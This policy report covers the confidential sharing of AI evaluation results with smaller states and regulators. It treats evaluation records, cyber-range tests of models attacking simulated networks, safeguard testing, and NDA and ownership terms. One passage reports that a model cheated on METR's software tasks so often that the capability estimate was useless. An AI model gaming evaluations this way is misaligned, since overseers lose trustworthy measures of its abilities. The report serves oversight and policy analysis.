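# Sharing AI Evaluation Results in Confidence with Smaller States and Regulators

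## Who tests advanced AI models and who depends on others' results

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most advanced models run such tests, as do some specialist organisations and a few governments. Most states and many regulators cannot run them, yet they have to act on the risks of the same models. One remedy is for a body that has evaluation results to share some of them in confidence with a government or regulator that could not have produced them, on terms that restrict what the recipient may do with them.

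On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In Britain, 32 government services went offline for a time. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that experts from the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to contain the fallout. A cyber agency in a small state may well run the same software, but it probably has no contact at OpenAI. It cannot test the model to find out whether it should take the tax portal down, or whether the next model will turn up flaws like this every month. A bank supervisor is in much the same position when it decides whether to make banks patch faster or let them connect a new model to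 customer accounts, with little beyond the developer's launch announcement to go on.

### What a test involves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies how much a model can help with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards prevent misuse, and how reliably it behaves as intended. To answer such questions, evaluators generally write or pick tasks, give them to the model with any tools it would have in real use, and score the results.

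A score alone can mislead. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, speaking in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking exists will pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way. So evaluators read the transcripts, which can run to hundreds of pages. They check whether the model found a real solution or stumbled on it by trying everything, and whether a failure was due to the model or a flawed question. They also do elicitation, which means experimenting with prompts, tools and sometimes further training until the model shows its full ability. An evaluator who does too little elicitation may report that a model cannot do something when it can. The evaluation record consists of the transcripts, scores, test items, method, conclusion and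 details of any weakness found.

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a model's release, when a bad result can still lead the developer to add safeguards or delay the launch. Only people the developer gives access to can run one. After launch, anyone with an account can test the public version, but they see only its replies, and the safeguards are on. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI site written soon after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, called the kind of access pivotal because testers learn more if they can examine a model's internals or try it before its final tuning.

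Testing an open-weight model doesn't require the developer's permission, because anyone can download its trained parameters. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of the US government's testing centre, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. A small state could assess the model too if it had enough staff and computers.

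### Who does the testing

Developers have the model, the engineers and the hardware, so they can test earliest and most. They also have a stake in the results. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, have less at stake but work on the developers' terms. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation, yet their companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out.

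AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and they are usually called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. They can run some national security tests that private testers often cannot, because the tests involve information that only authorised government bodies may handle. They also rely mostly on developers to grant access voluntarily. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and the US centre works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow evaluations before deployment, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported. The European Union's AI Office is unusual in having a legal right to broad access, because it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

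Testers need staff and other resources as well as access to the model. The think tank IFP, which wants Congress to give the US centre more money, estimated what those resources cost by talking to evaluation organisations and comparing staffing with AISI's. It estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, including a salary of $195,200. Many people who can do this work could earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made roughly this point to a House committee in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

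Computing power is a relatively small expense. IFP budgets it at 8% on top of staff and overheads, though that assumes someone has data centres to rent or lend. AISI, for example, has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Developing the tests costs more: IFP estimates $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, against $13.7 million for running them and monitoring the field. The tester also has to keep many of the test items private, because once questions and answers circulate, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability.

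Few governments have all of this. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which works out common testing practice. Its members are the European Union and nine of the United Nations' 193 member states (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US). Membership is only a rough guide to capacity, since some governments may test without joining and others may join but do little testing. A large AI industry doesn't guarantee a capable tester either. In a commentary published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo in November 2026, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote that China has no specialised central body for AI safety, and that many of its best experts work in private research institutes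 with no authority to demand access to a company's models.

### What the institutes have to spend

The same commentary puts the US centre's annual budget at $15 million and AISI's at almost $90 million. Both figures have a sound basis, but they are for a financial year that has now ended.

The commentary correctly calls the centre CAISSI, the name used on the official page of NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Older documents use different initials because the office was the U.S. AI Safety Institute before June 2025 and then, until recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its regular funding is less than $15 million. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more, gives the same figure. The remaining $5 million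 is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, and in November the Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. NIST's presentation *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to Congress for an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027.

The spending plans of AISI's parent department, DSIT (2025), show £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million into $161 million. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, which must be where "almost $90 million" comes from, and the £60 million planned for the current year is about $80 million. The Associated Press calls the American budget one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's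 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts the British institute at almost six times the American. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the loan and the Associated Press does not.

All of these figures may soon be too low for Britain. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the money. This is a one-off sum, which would triple AISI's planned annual budget if spent in one year or increase it by half if spread evenly over four.

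AISI reports more than 100 technical employees. Transformer says AISI has over three times the staff of the US centre, without giving a headcount for either, but also describes the American team as among the strongest technical groups in Washington. IFP estimates that a minimal US centre running only basic evaluations would need $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one $84 million. Salaries are lower in most countries, so a small state could do it for less, but its team's access to unreleased models would depend on companies that have little reason to respond to its requests.

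The smaller institutes in the Network have adapted to this. France's institute, INESIA, published advice on what evaluators should prioritize when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. It recommends first settling which decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision, then running light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems as people use them, rather than the bare model. This work is sensible, and some of it needs no early access, but it does not show a government what an unreleased model can do.

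### Three kinds of recipient

States with no institute are the largest group. They may have a competent cyber agency and central bank but nobody whose job is to test AI models. They need a conclusion they can apply to their own systems, and they have to take it largely on trust.

States with a small institute can do more with the results they receive. Their staff can read a method, rerun part of a test on a released model and notice a result that looks wrong. A well-documented test may therefore be more useful to them than someone else's conclusions. They can also contribute work in return, and the OECD-hosted essay *AI Safety Institutes* raises the possibility of institutes dividing the work by region or subject.

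Sector regulators in a country with a capable institute are easy to overlook, because their country appears well supplied. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the US centre permanent by law, said in January 2026 that its evaluations were "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But according to IFP, CISA, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, weeks after its release. CISA is not strictly a sector regulator, but a bank or energy regulator is hardly better placed. IFP also describes the briefings that policymakers get as infrequent and "sanitized." Britain seems to manage this better. According to Transformer, AISI works with the National Cyber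 Security Centre and feeds into regulatory regimes. The obstacle for these regulators is how their own government is organised, which ought to be easier to fix than a barrier between countries.

### Between publication and silence

Publishing everything would be the simplest way to serve all of these recipients, and a paper from Canada's AI institute comes close to recommending it. The paper argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with an exception for what it calls selective disclosure. It says evaluators should withhold test data on chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats, and what they have learned about breaking a model's safeguards, because attackers could use the material and it could end up in developers' training data. A cyber agency would often most like to see the material that is withheld.

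In June 2026 the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Later that month Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre's page still lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, so the halt may not have covered Chinese models. Foreign regulators that had relied on the published reports lost a free source of information, and nothing replaced it.

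Confidential sharing sits between the two. The holder can give a named recipient more than it would publish, and the recipient accepts limits in return. There is a fair concern that a private channel gives governments an excuse to publish less. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of this consequence should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye," which a confidential briefing does not do. But an institute can publish its conclusion and also send the details in confidence to those who need them.

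An evaluation result reaches a recipient through a chain of parties, and somebody has to agree at every step. The developer first decides whether to let a tester in. In the US this is voluntary, since no federal law makes companies report dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lee and Hedlin note in Delo. The evaluator then runs the tests and produces the record. The holder is the body that has the record and could pass it on to the recipient. The holder is often the evaluator, but a developer that tests its own model fills all three roles, and an outside firm may hand its findings back to the developer and keep nothing that it is free to share.

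AISI is the best placed of the government bodies that hold evaluation results. A British minister told the Commons in May 2026 that it was one of the only labs in the world that engaged with all the companies building the most advanced models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). A written answer two months earlier said that this close engagement made "information-sharing to mitigate risks" possible (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Much of what AISI shares goes to the developers, who can then fix the weaknesses it finds. AISI also informs allied governments and has a memorandum with the US centre on sharing research and model testing, but not all the states that need the results are allies.

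The American centre's official tasks, by contrast, include representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is in tension with supplying foreign regulators with evidence about American models. It is also unclear who would decide on a request for such evidence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report in The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

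## What an evaluation record contains and which decisions it can support

A foreign regulator that asks an AI institute for evaluation results could be asking for one sentence or several hundred pages. The record has layers, and its holder can share some and withhold others. For many decisions, the recipient needs very few layers.

AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because AISI published much of it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the same month. AISI ran two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it must attack a whole simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full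 takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Layer | In AISI's April 2026 post |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Yes, with its limits |
| Scores | Success rates, average steps, number of runs, and the spread between best and worst runs |
| Version and settings | Model name and token budgets, but not the exact version or whether safeguards were on |
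| Method | Outline of the tests and how they differ from real networks, with more about the range in a separate paper |
| Test items | None |
| Transcripts | None |
| Weaknesses found | No technical details |

### The conclusion and the scores

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test ranges have no active defenders and do not penalize the model for setting off alarms. An official with no technical background can use these findings because they describe what the model can do, to whom, and what the tests could not establish.

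Some conclusions are less useful. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, in a single sentence, stating that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious actors could do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) complained in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on.

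Scores let the reader compare models. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A cyber agency can use these figures to see how fast models' cyber abilities are growing.

A score means little without a point of comparison. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests only with those of other Gemini models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

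A score also needs a margin of error. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, the model would probably score between 74% and 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

With only ten attempts, the margin is much wider. A standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 11% to 60%, and that covers only chance variation on this one network, not how the model would do on another. But the width hardly matters to a regulator deciding whether to worry, because even an attacker with an 11% success rate has about a 69% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts.

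### Version, settings and method

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the model with the same name) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since the margins of error overlap widely. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. A regulator that knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could have kept using the April result without realising that the model had changed.

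The settings matter as much as the version. Evaluators limit how much work a model may do, measured in tokens (short pieces of text). AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit. In its study of long-term trends, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. A result from the trend study would therefore help a ministry plan for next year, but it could lead a bank to underestimate the worst case.

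Testing a model with its safeguards off estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, while testing with them on shows what the model will do for someone who uses the product as sold. Bowen and colleagues argue that a government needs both results, because the same dangerous ability can justify different decisions. If the model has the ability but reliably refuses to use it, the developer may be able to offer it as a restricted online service, but should not release the weights. If it doesn't refuse, the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve. A harmless model may be fine to release even if it refuses nothing, but the developer needs stronger safeguards before releasing a more capable one.

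A review of developers' reports found that companies rarely gave both results. OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the best exception. In April, AISI did not specify which kind of test it had run on Mythos Preview. The model attacked when AISI told it to, so any safeguards that were on did not stop it, but a reader cannot tell whether an ordinary customer would have got the same help.

The method is how the evaluators turned the model's behaviour into a number, and a small change in it can hide a large difference between models. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a set of virology laboratory problems, asking it to pick one correct answer to each. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. As Reed and colleagues recount, the organisation that wrote the test later ran it in the harder form it recommends, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored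 35%, a gap that OpenAI's scores did not show.

In NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, score every model by the same rules, and document and explain each change to their prompts. This is sound advice, but the guidance is for tests that a computer can grade. It leaves the problems specific to testing AI agents to other guides, and the attacks in AISI's ranges are agent tests. AISI reports that the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance. The current document also leaves out how to interpret results, which a recipient with no testers of its own would need most.

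### Test items, transcripts and weaknesses

Test items show what a test measured. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes the score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from the description whether the questions ask for facts that the model could look up or for planning that takes skill. One example, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would make this much clearer, and the other 32 questions could stay private.

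Transcripts show how the model succeeded or failed. In April, AISI explained that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the office computers in Cooling Tower, before it reached the industrial equipment that is the range's main focus. The failure was therefore weak evidence about whether the model could attack a power station, and a bare "not completed" would have falsely reassured an electricity company. AISI presumably learned where the model got stuck from the transcripts or logs, but it needed only one sentence to report it. A recipient can often get much of the benefit of the transcripts from such a summary if it trusts the person who read them.

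Testers may find weaknesses in the model's safeguards, such as a prompt that gets the model to help with an attack, or in other people's software, such as the flaws in PHP in October 2026. The developer needs the details of the first kind, and the software's maintainers need the details of the second. For nearly everyone else, the useful facts are that the weakness exists, how serious it is and when a fix will arrive. The Last Ones is a simulation, so few outsiders would have any use for a list of the weaknesses in its network.

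### What evaluators should disclose and withhold

The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including its uncertainty), and any conflict of interest.

When the test data are too dangerous to publish, the institute suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with made-up examples, instead of sharing it.

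In ISED's scheme, the amount of detail depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, and developers may get everything they need to fix a problem. "Trusted actors", such as governments, evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, fall in between and may receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. A small state receiving results in confidence belongs to this middle group. The guidance is least specific about this group and does not list which layers a trusted government should get. For methods of breaking safeguards, it gives members of the Network as an example of suitable government recipients, but most states are not members.

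*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria include the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the number of runs. The standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and does not fully cover experiments with human volunteers or attempts to break safeguards.

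The most valuable criterion for a regulator may be that a report states what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the evaluators decided this before the test. This information lets an official who knows no biology act on the result. STREAM gives an invented example of a laboratory test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work.

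STREAM also lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as an AI institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. Other governments then at least know that someone outside the company has seen the details. But the standard measures how well a company describes its tests, not how good the tests are or how safe the model is. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a badly designed test can meet the standard if the developer describes it fully.

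Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had written the reports before STREAM existed. Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison went unmet in all three reports. They all lacked an example question, full details of the elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so most other companies were probably doing worse. Developers may have improved since then.

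More recent figures on benchmark results in general are discouraging. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported a score on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

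These are mostly routine benchmarks rather than government security tests, so the percentages may not apply to an institute's private records. They still suggest that a recipient should ask for the version and settings, which take up a few lines and are usually far less sensitive than the test items.

### Matching the record to the decision

The French institute advises evaluators to settle first which decision their work will inform. This advice also suits recipients, who can follow it before they ask for anything.

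A government that wants to warn the operators of power grids or hospitals needs the conclusion, its limits and a date. After the Mythos Preview test, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. An operator can do all of this without seeing a transcript. The warning should describe the ability rather than name one model, because other models soon catch up. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* cites sceptics who say that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

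A government buying an AI system, by contrast, wants to know whether the version on offer works reliably in its own language, on its own tasks and with the safeguards it will use. It would learn almost nothing about that from AISI's result. The method and a few sample items would help more, because officials could see whether the test resembles their work. In the US, NIST's testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement. A small state could ask for the test materials and run them on the product it means to buy.

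Banks usually have better defences than AISI's test networks, and AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would perform against them. So the April conclusion supports a bank supervisor's reminder about basic security, but probably not a claim that the model could break into a large bank. To decide how fast banks must install patches, a supervisor would want scores over time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI calls such estimates uncertain, partly because they rest on few models and few long tasks. Still, a patching deadline based on last year's models could be out of date before it takes effect. If a bank wants to connect a model to customer accounts, the supervisor needs a test of that whole system, and an institute's general result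 cannot replace it.

Restricting or banning a product takes the most evidence, because the company is likely to object. The regulator should know which exact version was tested, the results with safeguards on and off, the method, and the margin of error. It may also need selected transcripts, or an expert who has read them and can answer questions. A regulator with only one sentence from a foreign institute cannot explain why the restriction should also cover a newer version of the product, or what the company must change to have it lifted.

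Preparing for incidents requires an up-to-date record. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that each country keep a secure, confidential register of advanced models. Developers would enter their evaluation methods and results before release and review the entries twice a year. They argued that such registers would help countries share information quickly in an emergency. A review every six months looks slow for models that can change as much in a month as Mythos Preview did, but a cyber agency could at least use the register to find out which models have a given ability and whom to call. Once an incident starts, the agency needs technical details of the weakness itself within hours.

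### How much a yes or no is worth

An invented example makes it possible to put a price on a one-line conclusion. All the figures in it are illustrative.

Suppose a regulator can harden a network for 2 million. If a new model has a certain capability, hardening prevents a loss of 20 million; otherwise there is no loss to prevent. Hardening is worth the money only if the probability of the capability is above 10%, since 10% of 20 million is 2 million. The regulator thinks the probability is 5%, so without an evaluation result it does nothing, and its expected loss is 1 million (5% of 20 million).

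Now an institute offers a yes-or-no answer that is always right. The regulator hardens the network only if the answer is yes, which happens 5% of the time. Its expected cost is therefore 5% of 2 million, or 0.1 million, which is 0.9 million less than without the answer.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test detects the capability in 90% of the cases where it exists and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. The probability of a positive result is then

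0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14.

Hardening after every positive result costs 0.14 × 2 million, or 0.28 million on average. The probability that the capability is present and the test misses it is 0.05 × 0.10, which adds another 0.1 million on average. The total is 0.38 million, 0.62 million less than with no result. The imperfect test thus keeps more than two-thirds of the value of a perfect one. Only about one in three positive results is correct, but that is well above the 10% at which hardening becomes worth its cost.

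The regulator needs some idea of how often the test is wrong. If poor elicitation caused the test to detect only half of the cases, the saving would shrink from 0.62 million to 0.26 million. If the false alarm rate were above about 43%, even a positive result would leave the probability that the model has the capability below 10%. The regulator would then do nothing whatever the result, so the test would be worthless to it. AISI gave no such error rates for Mythos Preview, but a holder with estimates could add them in one more sentence.

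The calculation gives this result because the regulator already knows how to harden the network. Suppose instead that the whole 20 million depends on one flaw in one program. Learning that the model can find such flaws would give the regulator reason to worry, but its engineers could not write or install a patch without knowing which program and versions are affected, and someone would have to know how the flaw works. Without those details, the regulator could only leave the service running at risk or switch it off, as Britain did with 32 government services in October.

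## Who owns the results and why developers restrict them

An institute that has an evaluation record often has no right to pass it on, so a regulator may not get the parts it needs even when it knows exactly which ones they are. The record may contain the developer's secrets, the evaluator's test questions and a government's findings, and each party can object to the release of its part.

### Whose record it is

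A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the developer's contribution to a result from the evaluator's. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with the safeguards removed), the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR used its own software tasks to try to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was useless. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

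The developer owns the model and normally keeps its rights in any information it discloses about how it built it. Trade secret law protects much of this information, but in most countries only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a developer lets its training methods circulate among friendly governments without written restrictions, it could weaken its claim against a rival that later obtains them. So a developer may ask for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) even if it trusts the recipient.

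The evaluator normally owns its test items and the text of its report, unless it has signed them away. It may keep the items secret even from the developer. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models may not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A developer that wanted to give a regulator the full record might therefore need the evaluator's consent.

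Transcripts contain both the evaluator's prompts and the model's replies, so the contract has to specify who controls them. Jointly written work raises a similar question. Google DeepMind (2025) plans joint reports with AISI, and unless the two agree otherwise, each may need the other's consent to release a draft.

A government institute may have a wider right to use findings than to disclose them. Evaluators from across the US government can take part in the American centre's tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so other American agencies can learn the results. This does not entitle the centre to send the results to a foreign central bank. In Britain, the AI minister told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator (transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial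 intelligence*, 2026). Such contact does not itself permit AISI to hand over a developer's file, and laws on confidential information may add further limits.

Having a copy of a report therefore does not by itself give the recipient the right to share it. Copyright may stop the recipient from reproducing the text, and a duty of confidence may stop it from repeating the facts. Nobody can own the fact that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but an official who learned it under an NDA may have to keep it confidential. A holder also cannot grant permission it does not have, so if a developer lets an institute use a result only for the institute's own work, the institute cannot authorise a foreign regulator to read it.

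### What is commercially sensitive, and for how long

Before launch, even the fact that an institute is testing a model can be sensitive, because rivals may bring forward their own launches. The six confidentiality levels in METR (2026) cover information about METR's relationships with developers and its access to unreleased models. The British government has sometimes kept such facts secret even after launch. In January 2026 it declined to say whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament.

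The rule seems to have exceptions, though. In July the same minister told Parliament that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A Cabinet Office spokesperson later volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The launch should end most of this sensitivity, but some models may never be released, so an embargo "until release" could last forever. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

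If a developer is listed on a stock exchange, an unpublished result may also be inside information. A bank supervisor's staff who learned that Google's next model had failed a safety test might know something that would move the share price of Alphabet, its parent company. In most financial centres it would be illegal for them to trade on it until the information was public or too old to matter, so a recipient would be wise to keep a list of everyone who has seen the result.

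Comparisons with rivals go out of date within months as new models appear, but until then they help salespeople and embarrass the company that came last. In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That courtesy is understandable, but an official choosing between two products would want such a comparison.

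A flaw in a model's safeguards is sensitive at least until the developer fixes it, and longer if the same attack works on other models. Afterwards, the developer may be happy to discuss it. NIST (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published posts about security improvements they made after tests by the American and British institutes. For those tests, UK AISI received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. These could still help an attacker after the developer fixed a particular flaw.

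Training details probably stay valuable longest, because a rival could use them for years. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that insights into how to build a model are harder to protect than the model's weights because they are widely distributed. A bank supervisor or cyber agency hardly ever needs to know how a developer trained its model, so the holder can usually leave these details out.

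### The terms that evaluators accept

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For example, it could have blocked the conclusion that rested on benchmark scores it had supplied, if those scores were still private. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

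Lucas Sato of METR has listed some of the cuts made to an earlier report that OpenAI reviewed, including details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He says none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions, and METR considers this kind of review reasonable. A regulator that wanted to check the reasoning for itself would still lack the longer extracts.

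The companies had less control over the *Frontier Risk Report*. They could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, but they had no right to approve the finished report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. In return, METR let each company leave silently at any point before it had approved the release of its information. METR also admits that needing good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR considered these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but OpenAI still had the right to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

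The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers more companies, although it relies partly on their own answers to a survey.

| Company | Terms for outside evaluators, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Need prior approval for pre-release tests under NDA, but not for independent tests of a released model |
| Google DeepMind | No publication terms given; company staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports |
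| xAI | May publish after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | May publish without approval once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information |

"Review and possible redaction" could mean a quick check for trade secrets or a delay of several months, and the comparison gives no deadlines. OpenAI decides what appears in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, but lets evaluators check its summaries of their findings for factual accuracy. Z.ai's terms look the most generous, but a right to publish after release does not help a regulator that has to prepare beforehand.

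An evaluator can avoid an NDA by testing the public version of a model, but must then accept the developer's terms of service. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers enforcing those terms might suspend the accounts of researchers who ran evaluations, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

Evaluators sometimes publish criticism even under restrictive terms. Anthropic argued in a 2026 report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) stated in its original published review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Such examples do not show that companies rarely suppress criticism, because a blocked report or an evaluator's silent withdrawal leaves no public trace.

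### What governments have agreed with developers

Britain has published some of its agreements, but they contain nothing on who owns test results, who may publish them or who may pass them on. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) offers AISI priority access to the company's most advanced models and more exchange of technical information for 36 months. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer and provides for continued research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Neither document is legally binding, but both allow for separate agreements that are. The confidentiality terms are probably in unpublished contracts, so a foreign regulator cannot tell in advance what AISI is free to share.

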